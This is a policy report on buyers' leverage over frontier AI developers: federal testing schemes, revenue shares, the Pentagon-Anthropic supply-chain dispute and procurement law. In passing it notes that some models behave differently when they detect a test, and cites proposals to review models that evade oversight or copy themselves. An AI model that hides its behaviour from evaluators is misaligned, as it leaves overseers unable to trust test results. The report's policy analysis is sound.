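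Nearly all buyers are unable to test a model for dangerous abilities themselves. The tests require specialists and often access to the model with its safeguards switched off, which developers give to only a few organisations. A published report doesn't fully replace that access. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure by any developer so far. Yet Anthropic kept important parts of the risk assessment secret, and outsiders couldn't repeat the safety tests.

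| What the buyer wants to know | Is the vendor's document enough? | Who needs to test or check? |
|---|---|---|
| What is the product for, and where does it work badly? | often, as a first filter | the buyer, by asking follow-up questions |
| Does it give right answers in our cases? | no | the buyer |
| Do its safeguards still work after an update? | no | the buyer for ordinary misuse, specialists for skilled attacks |
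| Could the underlying model help someone do serious harm? | only if the answer is yes | an independent evaluator with access to the model |

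## How much leverage do large AI buyers have over developers?

A buyer that wants an independent evaluator to test a frontier model usually needs the developer to grant access. The developer will agree if it would lose more by refusing than by agreeing, and the simplest estimate of what it would lose by refusing is the share of its revenue that comes from the buyer. By that measure, the US government has very little leverage over the largest developers, while a few private customers have a lot. But the government can also affect a developer's sales to everyone else, which this measure leaves out.

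### What federal contracts are worth

In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. SGNL Intelligence's *The Anthropic Paradox* (2026) gives the same figure for Anthropic's contract, which the company has since lost. Even if spent in a single year, $200 million would be a small share of OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, so the share would be 0.4%. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at the same pace, so the share would be 0.3%.

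The best-known civilian deals brought in almost no revenue. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of their chatbots for $1, and Google charged 47 cents. If 400 agencies had accepted OpenAI's offer, it would have earned $400. The developers presumably wanted officials to get used to their products before full-price contracts came up, so they may care more about future federal business than these sums suggest.

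The government's share has also shrunk quickly. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly $4.6 billion, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026), so the same $200 million would have been over 4% of it.

These percentages are rough. An agency may spend less than a contract's ceiling or spread the money over several years. The figures also leave out classified work and federal money that reaches developers through cloud companies and contractors, which would raise the percentages. Even if the omitted money came to $2 billion a year for each developer, ten times the Pentagon ceiling, it would be only 4% of OpenAI's revenue and 3% of Anthropic's. The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes the full price that customers pay through cloud companies, and OpenAI has told investors that this inflates Anthropic's figure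 by billions of dollars.

Buyers who provide only a small share of a developer's revenue may still bring in enough profit to pay for testing. In the earlier example, a vendor complied once the requiring buyers' share of its revenue exceeded the cost of evaluation and disclosure as a share of its total profit. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, which amounts to roughly $7.4 billion in profit a year. The example's hypothetical $0.9 million evaluation is about 0.01% of that profit. At the same margin, a contract worth the full $200 million a year would justify spending up to $22 million on tests.

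Delaying a release is much more expensive for a developer than providing test results. If a 30-day wait for reviewers cost a developer 1% of its yearly sales, it would agree only if the buyers who insisted on the wait provided more than 1% of its revenue. The same reasoning applies to safeguards that deter other customers. So a buyer of the Pentagon's size can reasonably hope to get test results, but it has much less chance of changing when a developer releases a model.

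### The largest private customers

The prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 for its stock-market listing shows how much larger its private customers are. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five of them provided about a quarter of its revenue in the nine months to September. *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion first-half loss, largely from accounting charges* (National Herald, 2026) relays a report that two customers provided about a fifth in the first half of the year. The table's dollar amounts are calculated from these shares, and its rows overlap because a large customer may buy through a cloud company.

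| Who pays Anthropic | Amount | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon, if it spent its whole ceiling in one year | $200 million | 0.3% |
| Two customers, January to June 2026 | about $3.3 billion | about 20% |
| Five customers, January to September 2026 | about $8.3 billion | about 25% |
| All customers buying through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, January to June 2026 | about $7.8 billion | 48% |

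The five customers paid about $1.7 billion each on average, over eight times the Pentagon ceiling. Anthropic doesn't name them, but some probably resell the AI inside their own software, because few organisations could use that much themselves. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time, so a threat to leave is more believable.

Most customers are tiny by comparison. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that more than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September. About 670 customers paying $1 million each would make up 1% of Anthropic's current revenue, the share needed to justify the 30-day wait. Only about eight such customers would justify the $0.9 million evaluation, if all eight would leave without it.

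The cloud companies look like the most powerful buyers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft let their customers use Anthropic's Claude through existing cloud accounts. They bill the customer, keep a fee and pass the rest to Anthropic. These sales grew from 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026).

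No single one of them could take away all of that 48%, because if Amazon stopped selling Claude, many of its customers would buy it through Google or from Anthropic directly. Cloud companies have more leverage through computing power, which Anthropic needs to train and run its models. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036.

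The cloud companies have mixed motives, though. Amazon owns roughly 9% of Anthropic and earns a fee on every sale, so it would lose money by holding Claude back until Anthropic had done more tests. The companies also sell their own models, so a tough condition on Claude alone could look like an attack on a competitor, and their ties to Anthropic have already drawn antitrust scrutiny. A condition on every model in a cloud company's marketplace, including its own, would be easier to defend and would also reach smaller developers that have no other way to find customers.

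### Buyer, rule writer and gatekeeper

Tillipman (2026), who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, argues in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer* that the US government has influence over developers that no ordinary customer has, because it is the largest buyer, writes the rules and controls access to federal business. The government may be the largest buyer in the economy as a whole, but it isn't Anthropic's largest customer, so the argument depends mostly on the other two roles.

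A government buyer's decisions can alarm a developer's other customers. After the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of Claude, more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with doubts, its lawyer told a judge, according to the Miami Herald. Some defence contractors dropped its technology, according to LightSource. Yet Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was almost 14 times that of a year earlier. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the company still warns investors that customers may delay purchases or demand extra protections in their contracts. Other developers may well have taken the episode as a warning, but a company growing that fast can withstand a lot of government disapproval.

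Tillipman's main claim is that a voluntary safety scheme can become a condition of doing business with the federal government in any of three ways.

Congress can pass a law about what agencies buy, as it did with Section 508 for accessible technology. Tillipman thinks vendors then made their ordinary products accessible because that was cheaper than keeping a separate federal version. Vendors' accessibility reports, at least, did become widespread, though they may not have been accurate.

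The president can also act without Congress, through an executive order that agencies turn into contract terms. Agencies did this with President Trump's order against "woke AI". Within a year, the Department of Energy had a clause that made compliance material to winning a contract and getting paid, and applied to subcontractors at every level. The Pentagon's version gives contractors 15 business days to respond to a written notice that a model's answers seem to break the rules, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*.

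The least visible route needs no general rule. One agency gives bidders a better score if they have taken part in a testing scheme, or counts participation as evidence that a bidder is reliable. Other agencies copy this, and a main contractor asks the same of its suppliers. Outsiders would see this only in scattered tender documents, if at all.

The scheme starts as a discriminator and becomes a floor. Tillipman thinks a discriminator is often more powerful than a floor at first, because it changes what companies do before anyone announces a mandate. A discriminator is also easier to introduce, though it gives each vendor a weaker incentive. Once most serious bidders have taken part, an agency can make participation compulsory without losing many of them.

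Developers with no federal contract can become bound by the same terms through the contractors they supply. A contractor that certifies compliance can face a claim under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, if a failure by its AI supplier makes the certification false. It therefore has good reason to write the government's terms into its agreement with the supplier, even when it isn't required to pass them on. A big contractor could probably get a developer to agree to this, but a ten-person firm would still have trouble.

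### FedRAMP and the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules

Tillipman's two main examples of voluntary guidance becoming a requirement come from computer security. FedRAMP began in 2011 as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget on how agencies should approve cloud services. It soon became a practical requirement for selling those services to the government, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Agencies had reason to use it because a central approval saved each of them from repeating the same security analysis.

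The Pentagon's rules began with a 2010 executive order on how agencies handle sensitive but unclassified information. They developed into the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which sets levels of security that defence contractors must reach. Contractors fought, narrowed and delayed the requirement for years, but few gave up defence work to avoid it. The Pentagon started to phase it into new contracts in November 2025.

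Both cases support the claim that federal guidance can become binding. But the change was slow, and an AI developer may replace its best model several times in one year. The suppliers in these cases also depended more on federal contracts. Many defence contractors earn much of their income from the Pentagon, whereas the largest AI developers seem to earn only a small part of theirs from the whole federal government.

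Tillipman also writes that such frameworks outlast the administrations that create them, but some don't. The Biden administration's memo on buying AI lasted about six months. The Orange Book's C2 rating became official policy in 1987, but agencies kept buying unrated software. FedRAMP probably lasted because it saved agencies work, while the Orange Book made them wait for outdated products. A scheme for frontier models could save agencies even more work than FedRAMP does, because few agencies could test a model for dangerous cyber abilities on their own. It would also give officials some protection from blame if a model they had chosen later caused a serious incident.

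### Three voluntary schemes

The US government already tests frontier models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that let CAISI's predecessor evaluate their models before and after release. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models.

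On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that set up a second scheme. The National Security Agency (NSA) helps develop classified benchmarks, and its director decides which models are capable enough at cyberattacks to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and Trump signed the shorter version after technology leaders objected. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

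A White House official said in August that the testing framework was complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). But the government did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*).

The third scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no new legal requirements, and that Trump called it morally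 binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the first deadlines. The companies must hire the auditor and form the team by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

| Scheme | Who tests or checks | Who gets the results |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | CAISI | the government and the developer |
| June 2026 order | the government, against classified benchmarks | the government, and developers "as appropriate" |
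| September 2026 accord | the company's own team and an auditor it hires | a committee of the company's board |

None of the three gives ordinary buyers anything to read. CAISI used to publish some of its work, but officials told it to stop public reporting while they put the June order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. Other developers also have nothing to copy when results are secret.

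The June order creates another difficulty for buyers. The NSA designates a model as covered when it is dangerous enough to need special handling. The designation is not a recommendation, but the order also tells the federal cybersecurity agency to help public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure get access to cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. A developer could therefore gain customers from the designation without having shown that its safeguards work.

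Companies may have had several reasons to agree to schemes that nobody could force on them. Tillipman points out that they could help write the terms, and that a voluntary scheme is the best argument against a compulsory one. They also want federal business. Meta offers a small test of this last reason, because it earns nearly all its money from advertising and so depends less on government contracts. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models for review in late June, when OpenAI, Google and others already did so. Meta's delay is consistent with that explanation, but it signed the accord three months later, and fear of regulation could explain all of these decisions just as well.

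### Does any contract depend on them yet?

As of early December 2026, no published federal contract term appears to require a CAISI test, a review under the June order or compliance with the accord. MeriTalk's summary of the General Services Administration's new AI clause, *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, includes nothing about frontier testing. The agency issued the clause one day before the companies signed the accord, so the clause could hardly have referred to the accord. A requirement in a classified contract or a single agency's tender could have gone unnoticed.

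The closest link between CAISI's evaluations and federal purchasing is a March 2026 agreement for CAISI to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI. If officials can see CAISI's findings when they choose a model, the findings will help them decide between models, even without a rule requiring agencies to consider them.

*New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, suggests that developers consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access when they plan a release, and says the scheme could become a basis for firmer oversight. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, instead describes the accord as a step towards companies policing themselves. The accord may still be easier to use in a contract than the scheme, because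 from January an agency could ask a signatory for its auditor's report, which should exist by then or at least be in preparation.

### A proposal to start with a floor

Three weeks before the June order, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, urged President Trump to immediately make safety review a condition of federal contracts. Under its proposal, a large developer would have to complete an evaluation before release and receive a "greenlight". Godoy explains in *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts* that companies whose models fail would be ineligible for contracts.

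The condition would apply to developers that spent at least $100 million in the past year on computing power to train frontier models, or that earn at least $500 million a year from AI. Reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, and could later extend to models that evade human oversight or copy themselves. CAISI would develop the tests and a standard format for disclosure. The group also wanted a public catalogue of methods and findings, with exceptions for trade secrets and dangerous details. Reviewers would have to step aside if their agency was in a lawsuit or contract dispute with the developer.

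The condition asks developers both to test a model and to hold it back if it fails, and the second takes much more leverage than the first. Keeping a contract worth 0.3% of revenue is a good reason to run a test, but a poor reason to hold back a model that every other customer wants. A developer that failed the review could give up its federal contracts and release the model anyway. The group seems to have recognized this, because it also asked for compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act and a new enforcement office that could fine companies.

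Critics attacked the idea of compulsory vetting a few days before the letter. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, argues that the cost of approval falls hardest on start-ups, so a licence protects established companies from competition. The proposal's thresholds would exempt most start-ups from the review, but a cautious official choosing between a reviewed model and an exempt one may pick the reviewed one. The exempt start-up would then have to seek a review anyway.

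Lyons also argues that nobody can certify a language model as safe, since even its developer can't predict everything it will do, and that a certificate would give false comfort. This is a serious objection to safety approvals, but a much weaker one to publishing test results, which needn't include a verdict on whether the model is safe.

The fight over 90 days versus 30 suggests that developers worry more about delay than about the price of the tests. Running an existing test can take only days, as the UK's cyber evaluations did. A fixed deadline would help developers plan, but reviewers who ran out of time might approve a model they hadn't properly examined.

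Tillipman accepts that the test questions have to stay confidential but objects to keeping the standard secret. A company that loses business because of an NSA designation can't find out what threshold it crossed, and the June order gives it no right to appeal. Tillipman wants CAISI to publish the method and accredit outside assessors, and the NSA to add the classified threats in an annex.

In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) instead argues that such reviews are too weak. Hatheway says that a review with no consequences isn't real oversight, and that most people who could carry one out work for the companies under review. Hatheway wants independent institutes with their own computers and funding. Lyons cites Anthropic's decision in April to keep its Mythos model from the public as proof that companies can police themselves. Hatheway thinks the same decision shows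 how much depends on the judgment of a few executives.

### What weakens buyers

A buyer's leverage depends more on finding one developer that will accept its conditions than on having a large budget, because a threat to leave works only if the buyer can go elsewhere. Nearly all of the 30 widely used AI agents in the index described earlier run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If all three refused a condition, a buyer would have to give up either the condition or the best models, and experience with the Orange Book suggests it would give up the condition. If one of them agreed, the buyer could move its business there, and the other two would have to choose between accepting the condition and losing the business.

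A shortage of computing power makes it easier for developers to refuse buyers' demands. Anthropic's draft prospectus described difficulty getting enough capacity from the cloud companies, according to National Herald. A developer that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses little when one customer leaves, because it can sell the same capacity to another. The revenue shares above therefore overstate every buyer's leverage, including that of the five largest, for as long as the shortage lasts.

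Customers are also becoming more dependent. The Indian Express reports that the customers Anthropic already had a year earlier were together spending roughly nine times as much by September 2026. A company that has rebuilt its work around a model in that time can't easily threaten to leave over a missing test report.

Cheap open-weight models give buyers an alternative, which helps them bargain over price but may not help them get safety results. The developer of a downloaded model may earn nothing from the buyer, and would then lose nothing by ignoring a request for those results. A strict condition that covered only closed models could even push contractors towards a free model that nobody has tested for dangerous abilities. The federal schemes don't help much with this, since CAISI's agreements are with the leading developers of closed models, and a foreign developer that never bids for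 federal work would lose nothing under the May proposal.

The companies that host open models for a fee do have revenue at stake. Several of them often offer the same model, so they could share the cost of one evaluation, like the fifty vendors in the earlier example. But they would have to repeat the tests on any version they had modified, and customers could still download the original and run it without them.

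## Can buyers use the same power to weaken safeguards, and what does the law allow?

A buyer can write any norm into a contract, including one that an AI system should do whatever the law permits. In early 2026 the US government tried to use its contracts to remove vendors' own limits on AI. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining restrictions on military use of Claude, and GSA drafted a similar term for other federal purchases. Officials thought that the law already sets the limits and vendors shouldn't add more, and they didn't think removing vendors' limits would make AI less safe.

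### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026, that version's usage policy allowed uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

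In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on autonomous lethal weapons and surveillance. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons alone, and it argued that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor.

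On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to every vendor, ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" term into all Pentagon contracts for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise government systems, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

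Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". That is at least ten times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

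### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged each in a different court.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, D.C., 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | a defence procurement law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
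| Did Anthropic fit? | no | yes, because it had trained restrictions into Claude |
| Why did officials act? | largely to punish public criticism | because the company refused a contract term |
| Result for the designation | the judge struck it down | the court upheld it, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials hadn't behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic to supply the military, which implied that the company was essential to national security. The day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The government later discussed using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work. Lin also held that officials had violated the company's rights to free speech and to a hearing before the ban. She accepted that the Pentagon may buy AI from whomever it likes.

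The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the second designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against judicial control of military technology during an active conflict. In September the majority ruled that the second law does not require bad intent. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority considered what a supplier does to a product, not why, and therefore treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a form of manipulation.

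Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that a "critical defense system" running on Claude might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had been worried about threats such as foreign sabotage, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or face possible designation as a supply chain risk.

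The courts also disagreed about free speech, although they were looking at the same events. In the extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority points out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and still won a Pentagon contract, and that officials acted only when negotiations failed. Lin noted that Anthropic had held to its two limits privately for months, and that officials threatened it only after the dispute reached the press. In their own memo, officials complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Negotiations failed and the dispute became public so close together that timing can't show which prompted officials to act. The memo is more direct evidence, and it at least partly supports Lin.

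### What the rulings mean for safety testing

The government's lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon has trouble evaluating them, Fortune (2026) reports. They argued that officials therefore had to trust the developer, and that they no longer trusted Anthropic. Lin replied that the Pentagon and cloud companies test each new version of Claude before approving it, and that the government's records didn't explain why this wasn't enough.

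This disagreement matters beyond the case because, if tests can't reveal hidden behaviour, a buyer with good safety-evaluation results still has to decide whether it trusts the company that trained the model. The government has a point, since some models behave differently when they detect a test. But the argument applies to every developer, as the government conceded when it accepted that Claude is no riskier than other "black box" models.

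The appeals ruling could also discourage disclosure, because developers may now worry that a detailed account of what their models refuse to do could be used as evidence for excluding them. The majority relied partly on cases in which Claude had refused government users' requests. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the Pentagon's version after deployment. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

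The same reading could help a buyer who wants stronger safeguards. If motive is irrelevant, a developer that removes a safeguard is also manipulating its product, and a later administration could try to exclude the developer for that. No one has tested this argument, and accepting it would give officials the same wide discretion that worried Henderson.

Contractors are already applying the ban more broadly than the designation requires. They may not use Claude "as part of the performance of" a covered federal contract, but National Law Review raises the question of whether that includes an accounting tool that supports the work indirectly. Some contractors may remove Anthropic's products entirely because that is easier than deciding which uses are covered. A safety condition with unclear boundaries could likewise lead cautious companies to drop products it doesn't prohibit.

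Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. Its main argument was that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that covers every contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it has reversed three major rulings in the executive's favour since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December. Until it does, the Pentagon's ban stays in force despite Anthropic's victory in California.

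### GSA's draft for everyone else

GSA published its draft AI clause on 6 March, two days after Anthropic received its formal notices. The clause gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Under the draft, the system also "must not refuse" a request because of the contractor's or its supplier's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts, a law firm that advises contractors, saw the clause as turning the Pentagon's demand into a standard term for every AI vendor.

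Suppose an agency asked an assistant to guess from the wording of benefit applicants' letters which of them have a mental illness. A vendor might prohibit such guesses because they are unreliable and intrusive, but the draft term would have required the assistant to comply unless a law forbade it. The term was aimed at filters, standing instructions and usage rules. According to Baker Botts, it didn't require developers to retrain their models.

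The government presented the draft mainly as a way to get ideologically neutral American AI. The case for these two terms is similar to the Pentagon's. An agency answers to Congress and the courts, so a supplier shouldn't quietly decide which parts of the agency's lawful work the software will do. This concern is reasonable, especially when the supplier can change its policy without notice.

EFF and three other civil-society groups asked GSA to start again. They argued that "lawful" is a weak limit because the government interprets surveillance law loosely. They also argued that it makes little sense to disable safeguards a company considers necessary. But EFF called using purchases to advance policy a "time-honored and often appropriate strategy" and wanted governments to withhold money from contractors with poor security.

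Baker Botts had more practical objections. The draft also required truthful answers, but developers often make a model refuse because it can't answer reliably, so a vendor might be unable to meet both that requirement and the restriction on refusals. A company that sells the same system in Europe might need safeguards there that the American contract prohibited. Vendors on GSA's schedule contracts would have had 60 days to accept the terms or leave, and those with few federal sales might well have left.

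GSA had dropped the ban on refusals by June, but the clause now in force can override a limit written in a usage policy. The clause is less likely to override a limit trained into the model, but since the September ruling, such a limit can help justify a supply-chain designation. The Pentagon's January instruction is separate from GSA's clause, so GSA's change didn't withdraw it.

### Who should decide how an agency uses AI?

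The government's case rests on accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can ban a weapon, but neither can remove the head of an AI company. Officials also need to know in advance what a system will do. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon call them in real time to request exceptions to the company's limits, which would be hard during a battle. If the three or four companies with the best models all adopted the same restriction, they would in effect set military policy for the whole country.

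The case for the developer starts with the fact that no company has to sell. A company that openly states which uses it rules out, and offers to help the customer find another product, isn't taking control of the army. It may also know more than the customer about how its product fails. Laws often take years to catch up with a technology, so "all lawful uses" can include uses legislators never considered. This argument depends on the seller being able to refuse without suffering too much harm, which is why the designation was much more serious than a cancelled contract.

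Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance may need different solutions. Its doubt about autonomous weapons was partly about reliability, which tests can help with. A buyer could ask for the error rates, run its own trials and decide whether the error rates are acceptable. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance would remain even if Claude did the job perfectly, so no evaluation can settle it. A law passed by Congress would be a better solution than a vendor's policy or a contract term set by a purchasing officer.

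### When is a state a buyer, and when a regulator?

The law also limits buyers who want more safety. Suppose a US state will buy AI only from developers that publish safety-evaluation results for all their models. The public would learn far more from this condition than from one covering only the model sold, but the broader condition is also much more exposed to legal challenge.

Two Supreme Court cases set out the main distinction between a state acting as a buyer and a state acting as a regulator. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin had refused to buy from companies that broke federal labour law three times in five years. The Court held unanimously that the state was acting as a regulator because it was punishing companies for conduct unrelated to its purchases, and that federal labour law left no room for state regulation of this kind. In the *Boston Harbor*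 case (1993), a Massachusetts agency required contractors on a harbour clean-up to follow a labour agreement that ruled out strikes. The Court allowed this because the agency wanted to get one project finished efficiently, as a private owner might.

A demand for test results on the model being sold looks like *Boston Harbor*, since the state needs to know what it is buying. A demand that covers all the developer's models looks more like *Gould*. The state could reply that a developer's record on other models helps predict the quality of the next version, which the state will probably receive as an update. This argument is sensible for related models but weak for an unrelated video generator.

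The distinction matters only if a federal law has overridden the state's power to regulate. Congress has passed no general law on safety disclosure by AI developers, so a state can require publication as a regulator, as California does. The condition on all models would probably survive a challenge based on *Gould* today, but it could fail if Congress passes a law that overrides state rules.

A Trump administration executive order of December 2025 told officials to draft such a law, which would override state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The draft was to leave alone "otherwise lawful" state laws on several subjects, including a state's own procurement and use of AI. A purchasing rule that works as regulation might not qualify for this exemption. The exemption also binds only the drafters, and Congress could leave it out. In that case *Boston Harbor* would still help states,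 because the Court said it wouldn't assume that Congress meant to restrict a state's ordinary buying.

The same order directed the Commerce Department to deny some broadband money to states whose AI laws it considers too onerous. The federal government was again using its money to discourage rules on AI, this time by pressuring states rather than a vendor.

Federal agencies face a different limit. The Procurement Act lets the president set purchasing policy to promote "economy and efficiency". Baker Botts notes that three appeals courts have applied to presidential purchasing orders a doctrine that requires Congress to clearly authorize policies of major importance. The firm raised this against GSA's March draft, but a developer could equally raise it against a federal demand for results on every model the developer has released. An act of Congress clearly authorizing such demands would remove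 the problem.

### Conditions on speech

Publishing test results is a form of speech, so the First Amendment also limits what American public bodies can ask. The leading case on grants is *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013). Congress had required groups that took federal money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Supreme Court struck this down 6–2, holding that a government can decide what its money pays for but can't use the money to control what a recipient says outside the funded programme.

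A public funder could therefore require a university to publish evaluations of a model that its grant paid for. A condition covering the university's other models would reach outside the programme, but it would require test results, which are facts, whereas the condition in the 2013 case required groups to profess a belief. Courts have been more willing to let governments require plain factual disclosures, at least in advertising. But developers might answer that deciding what counts as a dangerous ability is controversial, and a condition that required them to rate their own models as "safe" or "unsafe" would be harder to defend than one that required scores and methods.

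For contractors, the main precedent is *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), about a rubbish haulier who lost a county contract after criticising the county's board. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors too, but that courts must weigh their rights against the government's interests as a buyer. Lin decided that this test, which is more lenient to the government, didn't apply to the Anthropic ban, because a boycott that reached private business used the state's power to govern, not its power to contract. She added that the government would have lost under that test too.

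The courts disagreed, but neither required the Pentagon to keep buying from a company that rejects its terms. A state could similarly turn down a developer that won't publish its results. The state's legal position would be much weaker if it blacklisted the developer for criticizing the requirement in the press, or told its other contractors to stop dealing with the developer.

### Europe and world trade

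European law is stricter about conditions that go beyond the purchase. The EU's 2014 procurement directive requires the criteria for choosing a winner to relate to the subject of the contract. They can cover how a product is made, but the directive's preamble rules out criteria about a company's general policies.

The Austrian electricity case *EVN and Wienstrom* (2003) is close to the sample condition. A public buyer gave 45% of the marks to renewable power, and the European Court of Justice accepted that weighting. But the buyer awarded those marks for renewable electricity that a supplier could produce beyond what the buyer would use, which the court held was unrelated to the contract. A European hospital that gave marks for safety tests on models it wasn't buying would face the same objection. It could ask for tests of the product and of the model inside it, even if another company had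 trained that model.

The court also held that a buyer may not award marks for information it neither intends nor is able to check, because that would treat bidders who exaggerate the same as honest ones. This is a legal argument against relying on attestations. A European buyer that scores safety results needs a way to verify them, perhaps through an independent evaluator.

Trade rules also limit large contracts. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement covers only listed public bodies, including agencies in 37 US states, and contracts above set values. Members must treat each other's suppliers equally, and may exclude bidders only through conditions essential to showing that a bidder can do the job. A 1996 Massachusetts law penalised bids from companies that did business in Burma. The EU and Japan complained to the WTO under the agreement, but the dispute lapsed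 without a ruling. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that federal sanctions on Burma overrode the state's law.

The sample condition treats domestic and foreign developers alike, which removes the most obvious objection. As a minimum requirement, however, it might exclude a foreign vendor that could supply a well-tested product but keeps results for its other models private. Massachusetts had the same problem with companies whose business in Burma was unrelated to the goods it wanted. The agreement has exceptions for public safety and national security, but a state would have to explain why it needed results for models it wasn't buying.

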